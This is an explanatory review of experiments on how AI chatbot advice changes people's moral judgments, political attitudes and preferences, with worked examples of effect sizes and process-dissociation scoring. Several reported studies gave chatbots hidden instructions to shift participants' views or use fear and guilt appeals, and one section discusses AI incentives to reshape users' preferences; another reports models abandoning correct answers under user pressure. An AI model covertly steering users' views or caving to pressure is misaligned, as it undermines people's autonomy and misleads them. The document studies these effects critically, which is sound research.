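# How AI advice shifts moral judgments and stated preferences

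## What is measured when an AI's advice changes someone's mind

Many people use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as advisers. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), a study by Claude's maker, Anthropic, covered about 639,000 conversations from March and April 2026. In roughly 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives, on matters from health and money to relationships and ethics. Anthropic could not determine from the transcripts whether Claude had changed anyone's mind. Experiments can test whether AI advice does so, and researchers have run many since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, on moral dilemmas, politics, conspiracy theories and consumer choices.

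Suppose an office worker sees a manager promote a relative who performs poorly, and rates the promotion an 8 on a scale from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). The worker asks a chatbot whether it is really so wrong. The chatbot replies that managers have to rely on people they trust, and that the relative may improve. The worker then rates the promotion a 6. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had participants in Hong Kong discuss this scenario and others like it with a chatbot. For half of the scenarios, the chatbot had hidden instructions to shift participants' ratings.

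### Judgments, attitudes, beliefs and preferences

The worker's rating is a moral judgment, a person's verdict on whether an act is right, wrong or acceptable. An attitude is how far a person is for or against something, such as a policy, and is usually given on a rating scale. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) measured attitudes in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* by asking UK adults how strongly they agreed with statements of political opinion. A factual belief is what a person takes to be true about the world, for example that a secret group planned a disaster. Evidence can show that such a belief is wrong. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested whether dialogues with an AI weaken such conspiracy beliefs.

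A stated preference is what a person says they want or favour when asked, as distinct from what they do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) asked some participants to choose between two invented sleep supplements. One worked quickly but could leave people groggy in the morning, and the other worked slowly with less risk.

A conversation can change one of these measures without changing another. In *Interactions with large language models increase support for refugees*, Bashardoust, Bykanova and colleagues (2026) had 554 people in the UK talk with chatbots and compared several styles of conversation. A roleplay that put participants inside a first-person story had the strongest effect. Compared with a chat about daily life, it raised people's willingness to support refugees by 9.7 points on a 0–100 scale and their endorsement of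 refugee policies by 5.7 points. Their general perceptions of refugees, such as how threatening refugees seem, improved by an estimated 3.9 points, which could not be distinguished from chance. The researchers' conclusion that perceptions stayed stable is a little too strong, because they measured perceptions on a coarser five-point scale and with less precision, and could have missed a modest change.

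Earlier research without AI also found that correcting a belief can change some related views but not others. *Identity and inequality misperceptions, demographic determinants and efficacy of corrective measures* describes an experiment with more than 5,000 university students in Germany. Accurate information changed what the students believed about refugees' education, and those beliefs affected their worries about competition for jobs, but their general attitude to refugees did not change. In another experiment, people who learned the true share of immigrants in the population felt more favourable towards immigrants but still wanted the same policies. People usually have several reasons for an attitude, and correcting one belief does not change the other reasons.

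Advice can also change one part of a moral judgment more than another. Participants in the Hong Kong experiment changed their ratings of how wrong the acts were, but their views on how severely to punish the acts changed less, and inconsistently. A person can find the manager's favouritism less shocking and still want the same penalty. With only 53 participants, though, Teng and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect on punishment.

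An AI's effect on what people do has to be measured separately from its effect on their attitudes. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults in which an AI tried to persuade people to sign a real petition. In the second, the conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Among the 15 versions of the AI in the first experiment, those that most improved people's attitude to the petition were no better than the others at getting them to sign (the correlation between the two effects was 0.05). Telling the AI to use a lot of information had the largest effect on attitudes and the smallest on signing. The correlation is based on few data points, and in the second experiment all eight strategies raised signing by similar amounts, so there was little variation for attitudes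 to predict. Even so, a ranking of chatbots by their effect on attitudes is a poor guide to their effect on action.

The supplement study by Akbulut and colleagues found a similar gap. When the AI was explicitly told to use manipulative tactics, participants were more likely to switch their preferred supplement than those who only read information cards. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how many people gave up part of their payment for a trial of the product.

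### The basic experiment

Asking people whether a chatbot changed their minds is a poor way to find out. In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) showed people an answer from ChatGPT either for or against sacrificing one person to save five. Afterwards, 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice, but the verdicts they said they would have reached still differed according to which answer they had read. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), by contrast, 44% of participants said that talking to an AI had changed their views on US political issues, but that percentage doesn't show how much their views changed or in which direction.

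Measuring the effect of an AI's advice requires a comparison with the answer a person would have given without the conversation. Nobody can observe that answer for a single person, but an experiment can estimate it for a group. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the persuasive conversation. With enough people, the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, stubbornness and everything else, so a later difference between them comes from that conversation.

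The other group usually has a control conversation, a chat with an AI about something unrelated. Answers can drift for dull reasons: time passes, people get used to the scale, or they enjoy the chat and feel generous. The control group drifts for the same reasons, and researchers subtract its change:

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (control after − control before)

In *Just the Facts*, belief in the conspiracy theory did not change after a conversation on an unrelated topic, which suggests that talking to a chatbot is not enough by itself to change that belief.

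The choice of comparison can change the result considerably. In Bashardoust and colleagues' study, the roleplay's effect on policy endorsement was 5.7 points when compared with the neutral chat, but 2.8 points when compared with a flyer of arguments about refugees. The smaller effect, which narrowly missed statistical significance, estimates what the roleplay adds to reading a flyer. Akbulut and colleagues also used written information as their baseline, in the form of cards that favoured one side, so their results show what an AI conversation adds to one-sided reading.

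*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) includes a version of the trolley dilemma in which the only way to save five people is to push a stranger off a bridge. Among people who read ChatGPT's argument for the sacrifice, 63% called pushing him right, compared with 25% of those who read its argument against. A repeat of the experiment gave 70% and 27%. Because the study had no group without advice, the gap of 38 percentage points in the original experiment measures the difference between people who read opposing arguments. The effect of one argument compared with no advice would presumably be smaller.

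The effect a study can measure also depends on what the researchers randomise. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), every participant talked to an AI that tried to change their view, and a random subset first saw a warning about it. This design measures the effect of the warning but not of the conversation, because there was no group without a conversation for comparison.

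Ratings taken before the conversation make the estimate more precise, because people differ from one another far more than they change in ten minutes. They also show whose answers changed and what those answers were before. But they draw attention to the question, which can cause a demand effect, where participants change their answers because they guess what the experimenter wants.

The last measurement is a follow-up, in which researchers ask the same questions again weeks later. In their 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Teng's group found no significant fading after about two weeks. A single follow-up cannot show whether a shift is still shrinking.

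### Reading the size of a shift

Researchers report shifts in several units, and the same result can look large or small depending on the unit. In an invented experiment, 200 people rate from 0 to 100 how much they support a charge for driving into a city centre. Half then talk with an AI that argues for the charge, and half talk with it about cooking. Both groups average 45 before the conversation. Afterwards, the first group averages 51 and the second 46. The standard deviation (SD), the typical spread of answers in a group, is 25. If everyone above 50 counts as a supporter, 52% of the first group and 44% of the second now support the charge.

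| Unit | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scale points | 51 − 46 | 5 points |
| Standard deviations (Cohen's d) | 5 ÷ 25 | 0.2 SD |
| Percentage points of people | 52% − 44% | 8 percentage points |

Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation, allows comparison between studies that used different scales. It also depends on how much the participants disagree with one another. A five-point shift gives a d of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 10, but 0.25 if it is 20. In the Hong Kong experiment, the average wrongness rating fell from about 7.5 to 7.0 on a nine-point scale when the chatbot argued for leniency. Teng and colleagues report a Cohen's d above 0.8 for this half-point drop, which by convention is a large effect. The d is this large because the participants' starting ratings lay close together.

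The share of people who change sides depends on how many started near the cutoff between opposing and supporting. If half the group had started at 20 and half at 80, moving everyone five points would not have turned anyone into a supporter. An average shift of five points could also mean that everyone moved five points, or that one person in ten moved fifty and the rest didn't move.

"Percentage points" also means different things in different studies. Hackenburg and colleagues use the term in their 2025 results for points on a 0–100 scale of agreement. In the petition study, 19.7 percentage points means about twenty more signatures per hundred people. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, compares a ten-point shift on the agreement scale to walking into a bar mildly opposed to beer and leaving lukewarm about it, while still preferring white wine.

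### Preferences as a target

Shifts of this size would matter for any influential medium, but AI gives an additional reason for concern. Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, often define success in terms of human preferences. In a common method, people compare or rate an AI's answers, a second program learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the AI to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This gives the AI a preference-defined target, a goal that changes when the preferences of the people it serves change. For example, an AI told to keep a room at whatever temperature its occupant likes could succeed by heating the room or by convincing the occupant that cool rooms are healthier.

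Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that existing methods treat preferences as fixed. Their example is Alice, who asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that request and order fast food. Even if Alice changed her mind on her own, the assistant has a hard choice between her earlier and later wishes. If the assistant's remarks changed her mind, it is harder still to say whom it would be serving by placing the order. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) calls the attempt to build AI around human preferences "futile without the acknowledgment that AI can change human preference". The question behind all the experiments described here is what happens to the goal of serving people's preferences if the AI's own advice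 changes them.

An AI adviser has to change some preferences to be useful. People seek advice partly in order to want better things, and someone who stops taking a supplement after learning of its side effects has no reason to object to the change. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of research suggesting that people often form their preferences when asked about them. For instance, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. The paper also distinguishes passing wants from practical goals, a person's sense of who they are, and lasting values. A ten-minute conversation might change what someone says they want today without changing their lasting values.

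### Capacity and incentive

Discussions of this problem often conflate the claim that AI can shift people's preferences with the claim that an AI would have an incentive to do so. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour raises the reward, the numerical score that training pushes the system to increase. An AI can therefore have an incentive to shift preferences without wishing or planning to.

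Most of the experiments above test only how well an AI can persuade an attentive person when instructed to. The researchers told the AI which way to shift participants' views and paid participants to stay and listen. The results don't show whether ordinary training would lead an AI to do the same without instructions, which depends on how developers set up its reward.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) analyzes a program that selects posts for a reader and is rewarded for clicks. The program has an incentive to change the reader's opinions only if the posts affect those opinions and the changed opinions affect the reward. Designers can stop changed opinions from affecting the reward by basing it on the clicks they would predict from the reader's original opinions, as long as the prediction leaves out the effect of any change in opinion. The posts might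 still change the reader's mind, but that would not increase the program's reward.

Both links hold for Alice if developers train her assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. It may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by reminding her to eat vegetables, and she may end up truly content. A system with this incentive may still not influence its user if it has had too little training or data to learn that doing so raises its score.

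How often an AI tries to manipulate people is a separate measurement from how often they change their minds. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, 30.3% of the AI's replies contained manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when its instructions called for them, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Participants changed their views at similar rates in both cases.

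Carroll and colleagues note in their 2023 paper that a system that can easily influence people will often have an incentive to do so, because its reward usually depends in some way on what they do. The incentive is weak when the system's output barely affects people.

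## Short advice on moral dilemmas

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl repeatedly asked the first public version, which ran on GPT-3.5, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. They varied the wording, and ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. *The moral authority of ChatGPT* (2023), an early version of their paper on ChatGPT's inconsistent advice, describes how they then tested whether these answers influenced people.

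### The trolley experiments

Participants in the US read about one of two dilemmas. In the switch dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the footbridge dilemma, stopping the trolley means pushing a stranger off a bridge. Most people accept diverting the trolley but reject pushing the stranger. Before judging, each participant read one of six answers from ChatGPT, three for sacrificing one person to save five and three against. Some learned that the answer came from an AI-powered chatbot, while others saw the same answers credited to a "moral advisor", with every mention of ChatGPT removed.

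The advice influenced judgments in both dilemmas, and in the footbridge dilemma it changed which verdict the majority gave. In May 2023, Krügel and colleagues repeated the footbridge part with 1,269 people. In half of the conditions, they removed the supporting sentences from ChatGPT's answers and left only the recommendation. The table shows the share of participants who said that pushing the stranger was right.

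| Experiment | "Moral advisor" advised for pushing | "Moral advisor" advised against | ChatGPT advised for pushing | ChatGPT advised against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, with argument | 72% | 17% | 63% | 25% |
| 2023, with argument | 75% | 18% | 70% | 27% |
| 2023, without argument | 78% | 19% | 77% | 23% |

Removing the argument made no significant difference, whichever label the advice carried.

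Krügel and colleagues conclude that it hardly matters whether people know that their adviser is a chatbot. Knowing may slightly weaken the advice's influence, but it clearly doesn't eliminate it. In the first experiment, the gap between people advised for and against pushing was 55 percentage points when the advice was attributed to a moral advisor and 38 when it was attributed to ChatGPT, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). The gap was also smaller for ChatGPT in the follow-up. In the switch dilemma, the label had no detectable effect.

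Both experiments excluded participants who could not say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. In the first, this removed 1,084 of the 1,851 people recruited. People who ignored the advice were probably more likely to fail this check, so the effect among everyone who saw the advice was probably smaller than the reported one.

Because everyone got advice, the results don't show which of the opposing answers did more to change people's minds. Since most people reject pushing the stranger anyway, the answers in favour probably had the larger effect. But in *What Should (A)I Do*, a dissertation of four studies, Wolff (2026) found that across nine dilemmas about sacrificing people, advice to keep to moral rules, such as a ban on killing, reliably influenced decisions, while advice to choose the best overall outcome had little effect. The large effect in the footbridge experiments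 may therefore depend partly on that dilemma or on ChatGPT's wording.

Participants expected advice to influence other people more than themselves. In the first experiment, 80% said they would have reached the same verdict without the advice, while 67% thought the other participants would have.

### Why advice works without reasons

Krügel and colleagues suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Choosing between two bad outcomes is distressing, and a recommendation lets people decide without working out the answer themselves. They may then look for a justification. Among participants who followed advice that included an argument, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority but rated the identical text as more plausible (4.31 against 3.79 on a scale from 0 to 6). The researchers interpret this as rationalisation, in which people who cannot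 point to a chatbot's authority tell themselves that its argument was good. Alternatively, the participants may have expected little of a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised. In the published version, *Justification optional* (2026), the researchers say only that advice "might" offer an easy way out.

Another possibility is that participants already knew the arguments. The dilemma itself includes the main argument for pushing one person, which is that it will save five. A recommendation without an argument could therefore persuade people by drawing their attention to a reason they already had.

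Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested recommendations given without reasons on more ordinary problems. In one, someone has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then learns it would sell for $300 online. In their third experiment, 663 people in the UK rated what the person should do on a 100-point scale between the selfish and the generous option. They then asked an AI adviser their own questions and read its recommendation to choose the selfish option. With the recommendation, one group got sensible reasons, a second got a restatement of the problem, and a third got nonsense, including a claim that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200.

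The recommendation without reasons moved ratings 6.9 points towards the selfish option. With sensible reasons, the shift was about 10 points, based on the study's averages, but the difference between these two shifts could easily be due to chance. The nonsensical advice moved ratings 6.9 points away from the selfish option.

This result is hard to explain by anchoring alone. Anchoring is the tendency of answers to drift towards any value or option that someone has just suggested, even an arbitrary one, so it should have pulled people towards the selfish option whatever reasons came with it. If people accepted any advice that let them escape a hard choice, the nonsense should have persuaded them too. Landes and colleagues propose instead that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and adopt it if nothing looks wrong. They had not predicted that the nonsense would backfire, though,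 and participants may have taken such absurd advice as a sign that the experimenters wanted them to reject it. Anchoring could still account for part of the bare recommendation's effect.

The laptop problem also suggests that relief from distress is less important, because a choice over $100 causes little distress. People may follow advice on such questions because they have no firm opinion to begin with.

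### When the AI challenges a first judgment

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) asked 56 students aged 19 to 28 and 74 people aged 65 to 83 in Japan to judge both trolley dilemmas and to rate their confidence and the difficulty of each judgment. Participants then watched a recording of ChatGPT (GPT-4o) arguing against their answer from five perspectives. They read the text aloud and judged again.

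About a third of participants reversed their verdict:

| Group | Switch dilemma | Footbridge dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Younger adults | 23% | 32% |
| Older adults | 39% | 41% |
| All participants | 32% | 37% |

Older adults and students did not differ significantly in how often they reversed their verdicts (p = 0.08), although older adults changed their ratings more than students did in the switch dilemma. Of the older adults, 12% had ever used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, compared with 84% of the students, so any difference could come from unfamiliarity with the technology as well as from age. In the footbridge dilemma, older adults who reversed their verdict scored lower on nearly all of the cognitive tests than those who did not.

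In both dilemmas, people who found the judgment difficult were more likely to reverse it. Lower confidence also predicted reversals in the switch dilemma. Both findings fit the idea that people with weak opinions are easier to sway. The effect of difficulty also fits the cheap-way-out account, since people would most want to escape the hardest choices. But these participants had already chosen once, and Wolff also found that people often revised a decision when opposing advice arrived afterwards. People who have already decided have less need of a way out, so weak opinions seem to explain these reversals better.

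The counterarguments probably caused fewer reversals than the table suggests. No group judged the dilemmas twice without a counterargument, and some people near the midpoint of the scale would have crossed it anyway. The setting also made a demand effect likely. An experimenter reminded participants of their first answer just before the AI contradicted it, and told them only at the end that the AI had not found their judgment wrong. On the other hand, the counterarguments were recorded, and longer discussions with a chatbot that can respond to objections may persuade more people.

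### Distrust of AI advisers

In four studies with 2,604 participants, Myers and Everett (2025) found that people said they trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones. Even people who agreed with an AI's moral advice expected to disagree with the AI in future, according to the University of Kent's article *People's trust in AI systems to make moral decisions is still some way off*. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) describes the same preference for human advisers among 6,896 people in 12 countries, but they still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice.

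*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) found apparently stronger resistance. Participants read justifications for moral and other choices, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. They agreed less with those they believed an AI had written, whoever the real author was. But participants may have guessed that an AI wrote a justification because they disliked it, which would produce the same pattern even if the source had no effect on agreement. Krügel and colleagues and Landes and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the labels at random, and found little or no effect on judgments.

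When people don't know the source, they often rate AI moral advice highly. *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024) reports that US adults rated GPT-4's moral reasoning above that of humans on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice* (2026) describes a blind comparison between ChatGPT and Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher and *New York Times* ethics columnist. Participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time. In a further study, people who at first resisted AI advice became more accepting after seeing some.

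People may follow an AI's advice even after it has given them useless answers in the same session. In the second experiment by Landes and colleagues, 490 people used an AI adviser that gave either helpful or useless answers. The useless version recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant for dealing with teammates who don't do their share of the work. Participants rated its advice 71 points lower than the helpful version's on a 100-point scale. Both versions then gave the same sensible-sounding advice about a new dilemma. When that advice favoured the selfish option, participants' ratings of the dilemma moved by about 18 points with either version.

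People can distrust AI advisers in general and still agree with a particular piece of AI advice. A trust rating reflects how reliable someone expects an adviser to be across many cases, or which adviser they would choose. In the experiments, participants only have to decide whether one recommendation looks reasonable. The difference in trust can also be small. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, participants rated the reliability of a philosopher's moral advice at 58 out of 100 and that of the same advice from ChatGPT at 51. Distrust may do more to stop people from asking an AI about a moral problem at all, but these experiments cannot detect that effect because they show every participant the advice.

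### Inconsistent verdicts

By the time Krügel and colleagues wrote their follow-up, ChatGPT recognised the trolley dilemma and no longer took sides. But AI models still give verdicts on everyday conflicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They had an AI rewrite each post in several ways and asked four other models who was at fault.

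Trivial edits to a post, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts, about the same share that changed when the models got the identical post again. Retelling the story from a different point of view, such as the third person, altered 24.3%. The rewriting may have changed the emphasis of some stories, although two reviewers judged that all 100 posts they checked kept the same conflict. The models blamed only the narrator in 38% of cases when they were asked for a verdict, but in 9% when they were given the story without any instructions.

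Pressure from a user can also change a model's answer. In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) told nine models that experts or most people favoured a particular answer. On factual questions, the models gave up 40% of their wrong answers and 32% of their right ones. On moral questions, both rates were 37%, and Kim and Flanigan conclude that the models cannot tell good moral pressure from bad. However, the models' first answers to the moral questions matched the test's answer key only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. If the key is unrelated to how the models judge, there is little reason to expect pressure towards it to work better than pressure away from it. The evidence is stronger that many models give way easily, though they differ widely. GPT-4o gave up a correct moral answer in 13% of cases, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini did so in 68%.

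Both papers appeared in 2026 but tested models from 2024 and 2025. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments* (2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model gave the same verdict on both wordings of a scenario in at least nine of ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few for a precise rate, and rewording is a milder test than a change of perspective.

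A model that does well on one test of consistency may do poorly on another. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model that researchers trained to keep its verdict when the order of presentation changed. When each party to a conflict told their side, the trained model agreed with both in 44% of cases, compared with 45% before training. The newest of these models therefore seem fairly stable when a user rewords a question, but there is much less evidence that they are stable when a different person tells the story.

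If a model's advice depends on wording, so does the direction in which it moves people. The first footbridge experiment gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. If a certain wording produces advice in favour with probability *p*, the shares for advice labelled as ChatGPT's, 25% and 63%, give:

share who call pushing right = 25% + 38% × *p*

When a question is worded so that the AI advises in favour one time in five, about 33% of people judge in favour, compared with about 55% when the wording produces that advice four times in five. Wording can therefore change the majority verdict on the same dilemma. When users word their questions in many different ways, shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out, leaving average opinion unchanged even though many individuals have changed their minds.

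A more consistent model might influence people just as much, but it would move them in the same direction however they worded the question. Krügel and colleagues hoped that consistent advice could improve people's moral judgments, but a consistent adviser with bad judgment would lead everyone who asked toward the same mistake.

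## Moral discussions with an AI that argues for one side

ChatGPT's advice on the trolley problem was a few sentences about one dilemma, and the next person to ask could get the opposite answer. An AI that applied the same moral principle in every conversation might change how people approach moral problems in general. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* with two versions of OpenAI's model GPT-4o. One reasoned from deontology, the view that some acts, such as killing an innocent person, are wrong even when they would do more good than harm. The other reasoned from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best overall consequences.

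In the first of two experiments, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas on their own. A week later, each person was randomly assigned one of the chatbots, discussed each dilemma with it, and then judged that dilemma again. The discussions averaged two or three exchanges per dilemma. After another two weeks, they judged the dilemmas a third time, without a chatbot.

Lyu and colleagues saw reasons why an AI might or might not persuade people on moral questions. People often resist moral arguments because they suspect the speaker of having an agenda, and they may suspect a machine less. But they may also think that a machine without feelings shouldn't make moral arguments. The experiments can't show which of these reactions people had, because no human made the same arguments for comparison.

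### How process dissociation works

Someone who becomes more willing to sacrifice one person to save five may care more about the consequences, or may object less to causing harm. Counting how often people accept the sacrifice doesn't show which has changed, so Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a scoring method that estimates the two inclinations separately. Conway and Gawronski adapted it from memory research in 2013.

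*Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations* (Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch, 2020) illustrates the method with a car accident. In one version, a driver can avoid hitting a mother and her child only by swerving into an old lady. This dilemma is called incongruent because the deontological inclination to avoid causing harm conflicts with the utilitarian inclination to save more people. In the other version, swerving would hit a group of children, so both inclinations count against it and the dilemma is called congruent. The full set has ten dilemmas of each type.

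The method assumes that a person decides by the consequences with probability *U*. If they don't, they reject the harmful act because it is harmful with probability *D*, and otherwise accept it. In a congruent dilemma, both routes can lead to rejection. In an incongruent dilemma, only the second can. If P(reject harm | congruent) stands for the share of congruent dilemmas in which someone rejects the harmful act, then:

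P(reject harm | congruent) = U + (1 − U) × D

P(reject harm | incongruent) = (1 − U) × D

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives *U*, and rearranging the second gives *D*:

U = P(reject harm | congruent) − P(reject harm | incongruent)

D = P(reject harm | incongruent) / (1 − U)

Suppose someone rejects the harmful act in 9 of the 10 congruent dilemmas and 5 of the 10 incongruent ones. Their *U* is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, and their *D* is 0.5 / 0.6 = 0.83. The table shows how the scores change if the person then changes some answers.

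| Congruent rejected | Incongruent rejected | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

In the second row, the person has changed two answers, which raises *U* and slightly lowers *D*. Someone who rejected every congruent harm and accepted every incongruent one would have a *U* of 1, so calculating *D* would mean dividing by zero. Lyu and colleagues excluded five people across their two experiments for this reason.

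*Challenges in Process Dissociation Measures for Moral Cognition* (Kunnari, Sundvall and Laakasuo, 2020) points out that it is hard to change one score alone because the formula for *D* contains *U*. To raise *D* alone, a person has to reject more harmful acts of both types by the same amount, as in the last row. Someone who already rejects nearly every congruent harm has little room to do so.

Kunnari and colleagues also found that the scores are unreliable for individuals. They had 1,010 people answer nine of the ten pairs of dilemmas, divided the pairs into two halves and calculated the scores from each half. The correlation between the halves, corrected for their shorter length, was only about 0.3 for both *U* and *D*. This matters less when comparing groups, because individual errors largely cancel out in an average. If anything, the noise makes Cohen's d smaller by spreading the scores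 out.

The names of the scores can also mislead, because the scores describe only a pattern of answers to questions about causing harm. A high *U* doesn't mean someone accepts utilitarian philosophy, and Ludwig and colleagues note that *D* may reflect a gut aversion to harmful acts as well as deliberate attention to moral rules.

### The size of the shift

Lyu and colleagues report the scores in rescaled form, so that one unit is roughly one standard deviation:

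| Chatbot and score | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological chatbot, D | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Deontological chatbot, U | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian chatbot, D | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian chatbot, U | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its principle and did not significantly change the other. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by a Cohen's d of 0.90 on *D* and 0.98 on *U*. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

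The gap shrank by about 40% for *D* and 25% for *U*, although the abstract describes this as "only slight decay". Lyu and colleagues also suggest that utilitarian shifts last longer than deontological ones, because only the decline in *D* was statistically significant. But the declines were similar, at 0.23 units for *D* and 0.16 for *U*, and significance in only one group does not show that the groups differ.

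The second experiment involved 274 people in the US, some of whom judged the dilemmas without talking to an AI. Compared with this control group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot had a higher *D* (d = 0.77), and people who talked to the utilitarian chatbot had a higher *U* (d = 0.67). These effects are smaller than the immediate gaps in the first experiment, as expected, because those gaps were between people who had talked to opposing chatbots. The control group didn't discuss the dilemmas, so the chatbots might have influenced people partly by making them think for longer, but that can't explain why the two chatbots moved people in different directions.

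In this experiment, the deontological chatbot also lowered *U* (d = −0.75), almost as much as it raised *D*. This is likely because people had little room to reject more congruent harms, as Kunnari and colleagues' analysis implies. People who already reject most of those harms can follow a deontological chatbot mainly by rejecting more incongruent ones, which lowers *U*. It is probably more accurate to say that this chatbot made people reject more harmful acts than that it strengthened one inclination without changing the other.

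The immediate effects are large partly because of how Lyu and colleagues measured them. Participants judged each dilemma just after a chatbot had applied its principle to it. The immediate scores therefore add up the effects of 20 separate pieces of advice, and participants could have followed all 20 without adopting the principle behind them.

### Did people adopt the principle?

Lyu and colleagues argue that the lasting shifts suggest "deep internalization rather than superficial agreement", by which they mean that people accepted the chatbot's arguments as their own and did not just go along with them. The follow-up does count against mere politeness, because the groups still differed when participants answered alone, two weeks after their last contact with the chatbot.

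But the follow-up used the same 20 dilemmas that participants had discussed. Someone who remembered deciding that the driver should swerve could give the same answer again without applying any principle, perhaps to be consistent. Lyu and colleagues consider two weeks long enough to limit the influence of memory. New dilemmas would have been a better test because participants would have had no earlier answers to repeat.

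People's moral judgments can change within a week even without AI advice. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, 288 people rated six dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save five, then rated them again about a week later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the stories harder to recognise. About 49% of the ratings changed, and 14% crossed the midpoint between "should do it" and "should not do it". Many people seem to have no settled opinion on such dilemmas. This much variation could easily have obscured the remaining gap in Lyu and colleagues' experiment, which makes that gap more impressive.

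The first experiment had no group without an AI, so it can't show how much of the lasting gap each chatbot produced. This doesn't cast doubt on the gap itself, because practice or the passing of time would have affected both groups about equally. Dropouts are a slightly bigger concern, because 34 of the 160 participants did not complete all three sessions. If people who disliked their chatbot's arguments were more likely to leave, those who stayed would have been easier to persuade than the original group.

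Participants may also have changed their minds about the facts of a dilemma rather than the principle. Lyu and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes reject a harmful act because they doubt that it would bring the promised benefit. Kunnari and colleagues found signs that people reinterpret dilemmas. More than a quarter of their participants accepted torture even to prevent a bombing that would only damage property, and the researchers suspect that some of them imagined a greater danger. If a chatbot convinced people that the benefit was certain, *U* would rise even if they cared no more about consequences than before.

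### From dilemmas to policies

A change in people's general moral outlook should also affect their opinions on topics they have not discussed with the chatbot. In the second experiment, Lyu and colleagues asked participants to imagine that their local government was considering 11 new policies, including abortion rights, mandatory vaccination, the death penalty and a ban on most private gun ownership. The chatbots had not mentioned any of them. Participants rated their agreement with each policy and their likelihood of voting for it on seven-point scales.

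Lyu and colleagues conclude that the deontological chatbot made people more negative about the policies. They base this on a mediation analysis, which tries to estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate change, in this case the change in *D*:

total effect = direct effect + indirect effect

indirect effect = (chatbot's effect on D) × (relation between D and the policy rating)

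The indirect effects of the deontological chatbot were negative and statistically significant for agreement with 10 of the policies and for voting on all 11. The largest was for abortion rights, with an estimated effect on agreement of −0.52 points, and most of the others were between −0.2 and −0.45. The utilitarian chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy. Lyu and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that people who focus on consequences still disagree about what the consequences will be.

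The article does not report the total effects, which would show whether people who talked to the chatbot ended up with different opinions on the policies from people who did not. It refers readers to a supplement for the full analysis. An indirect effect can be negative even when the total effect is zero, if the chatbot also shifts opinions in the opposite direction by another route. The fall in *U* may be one.

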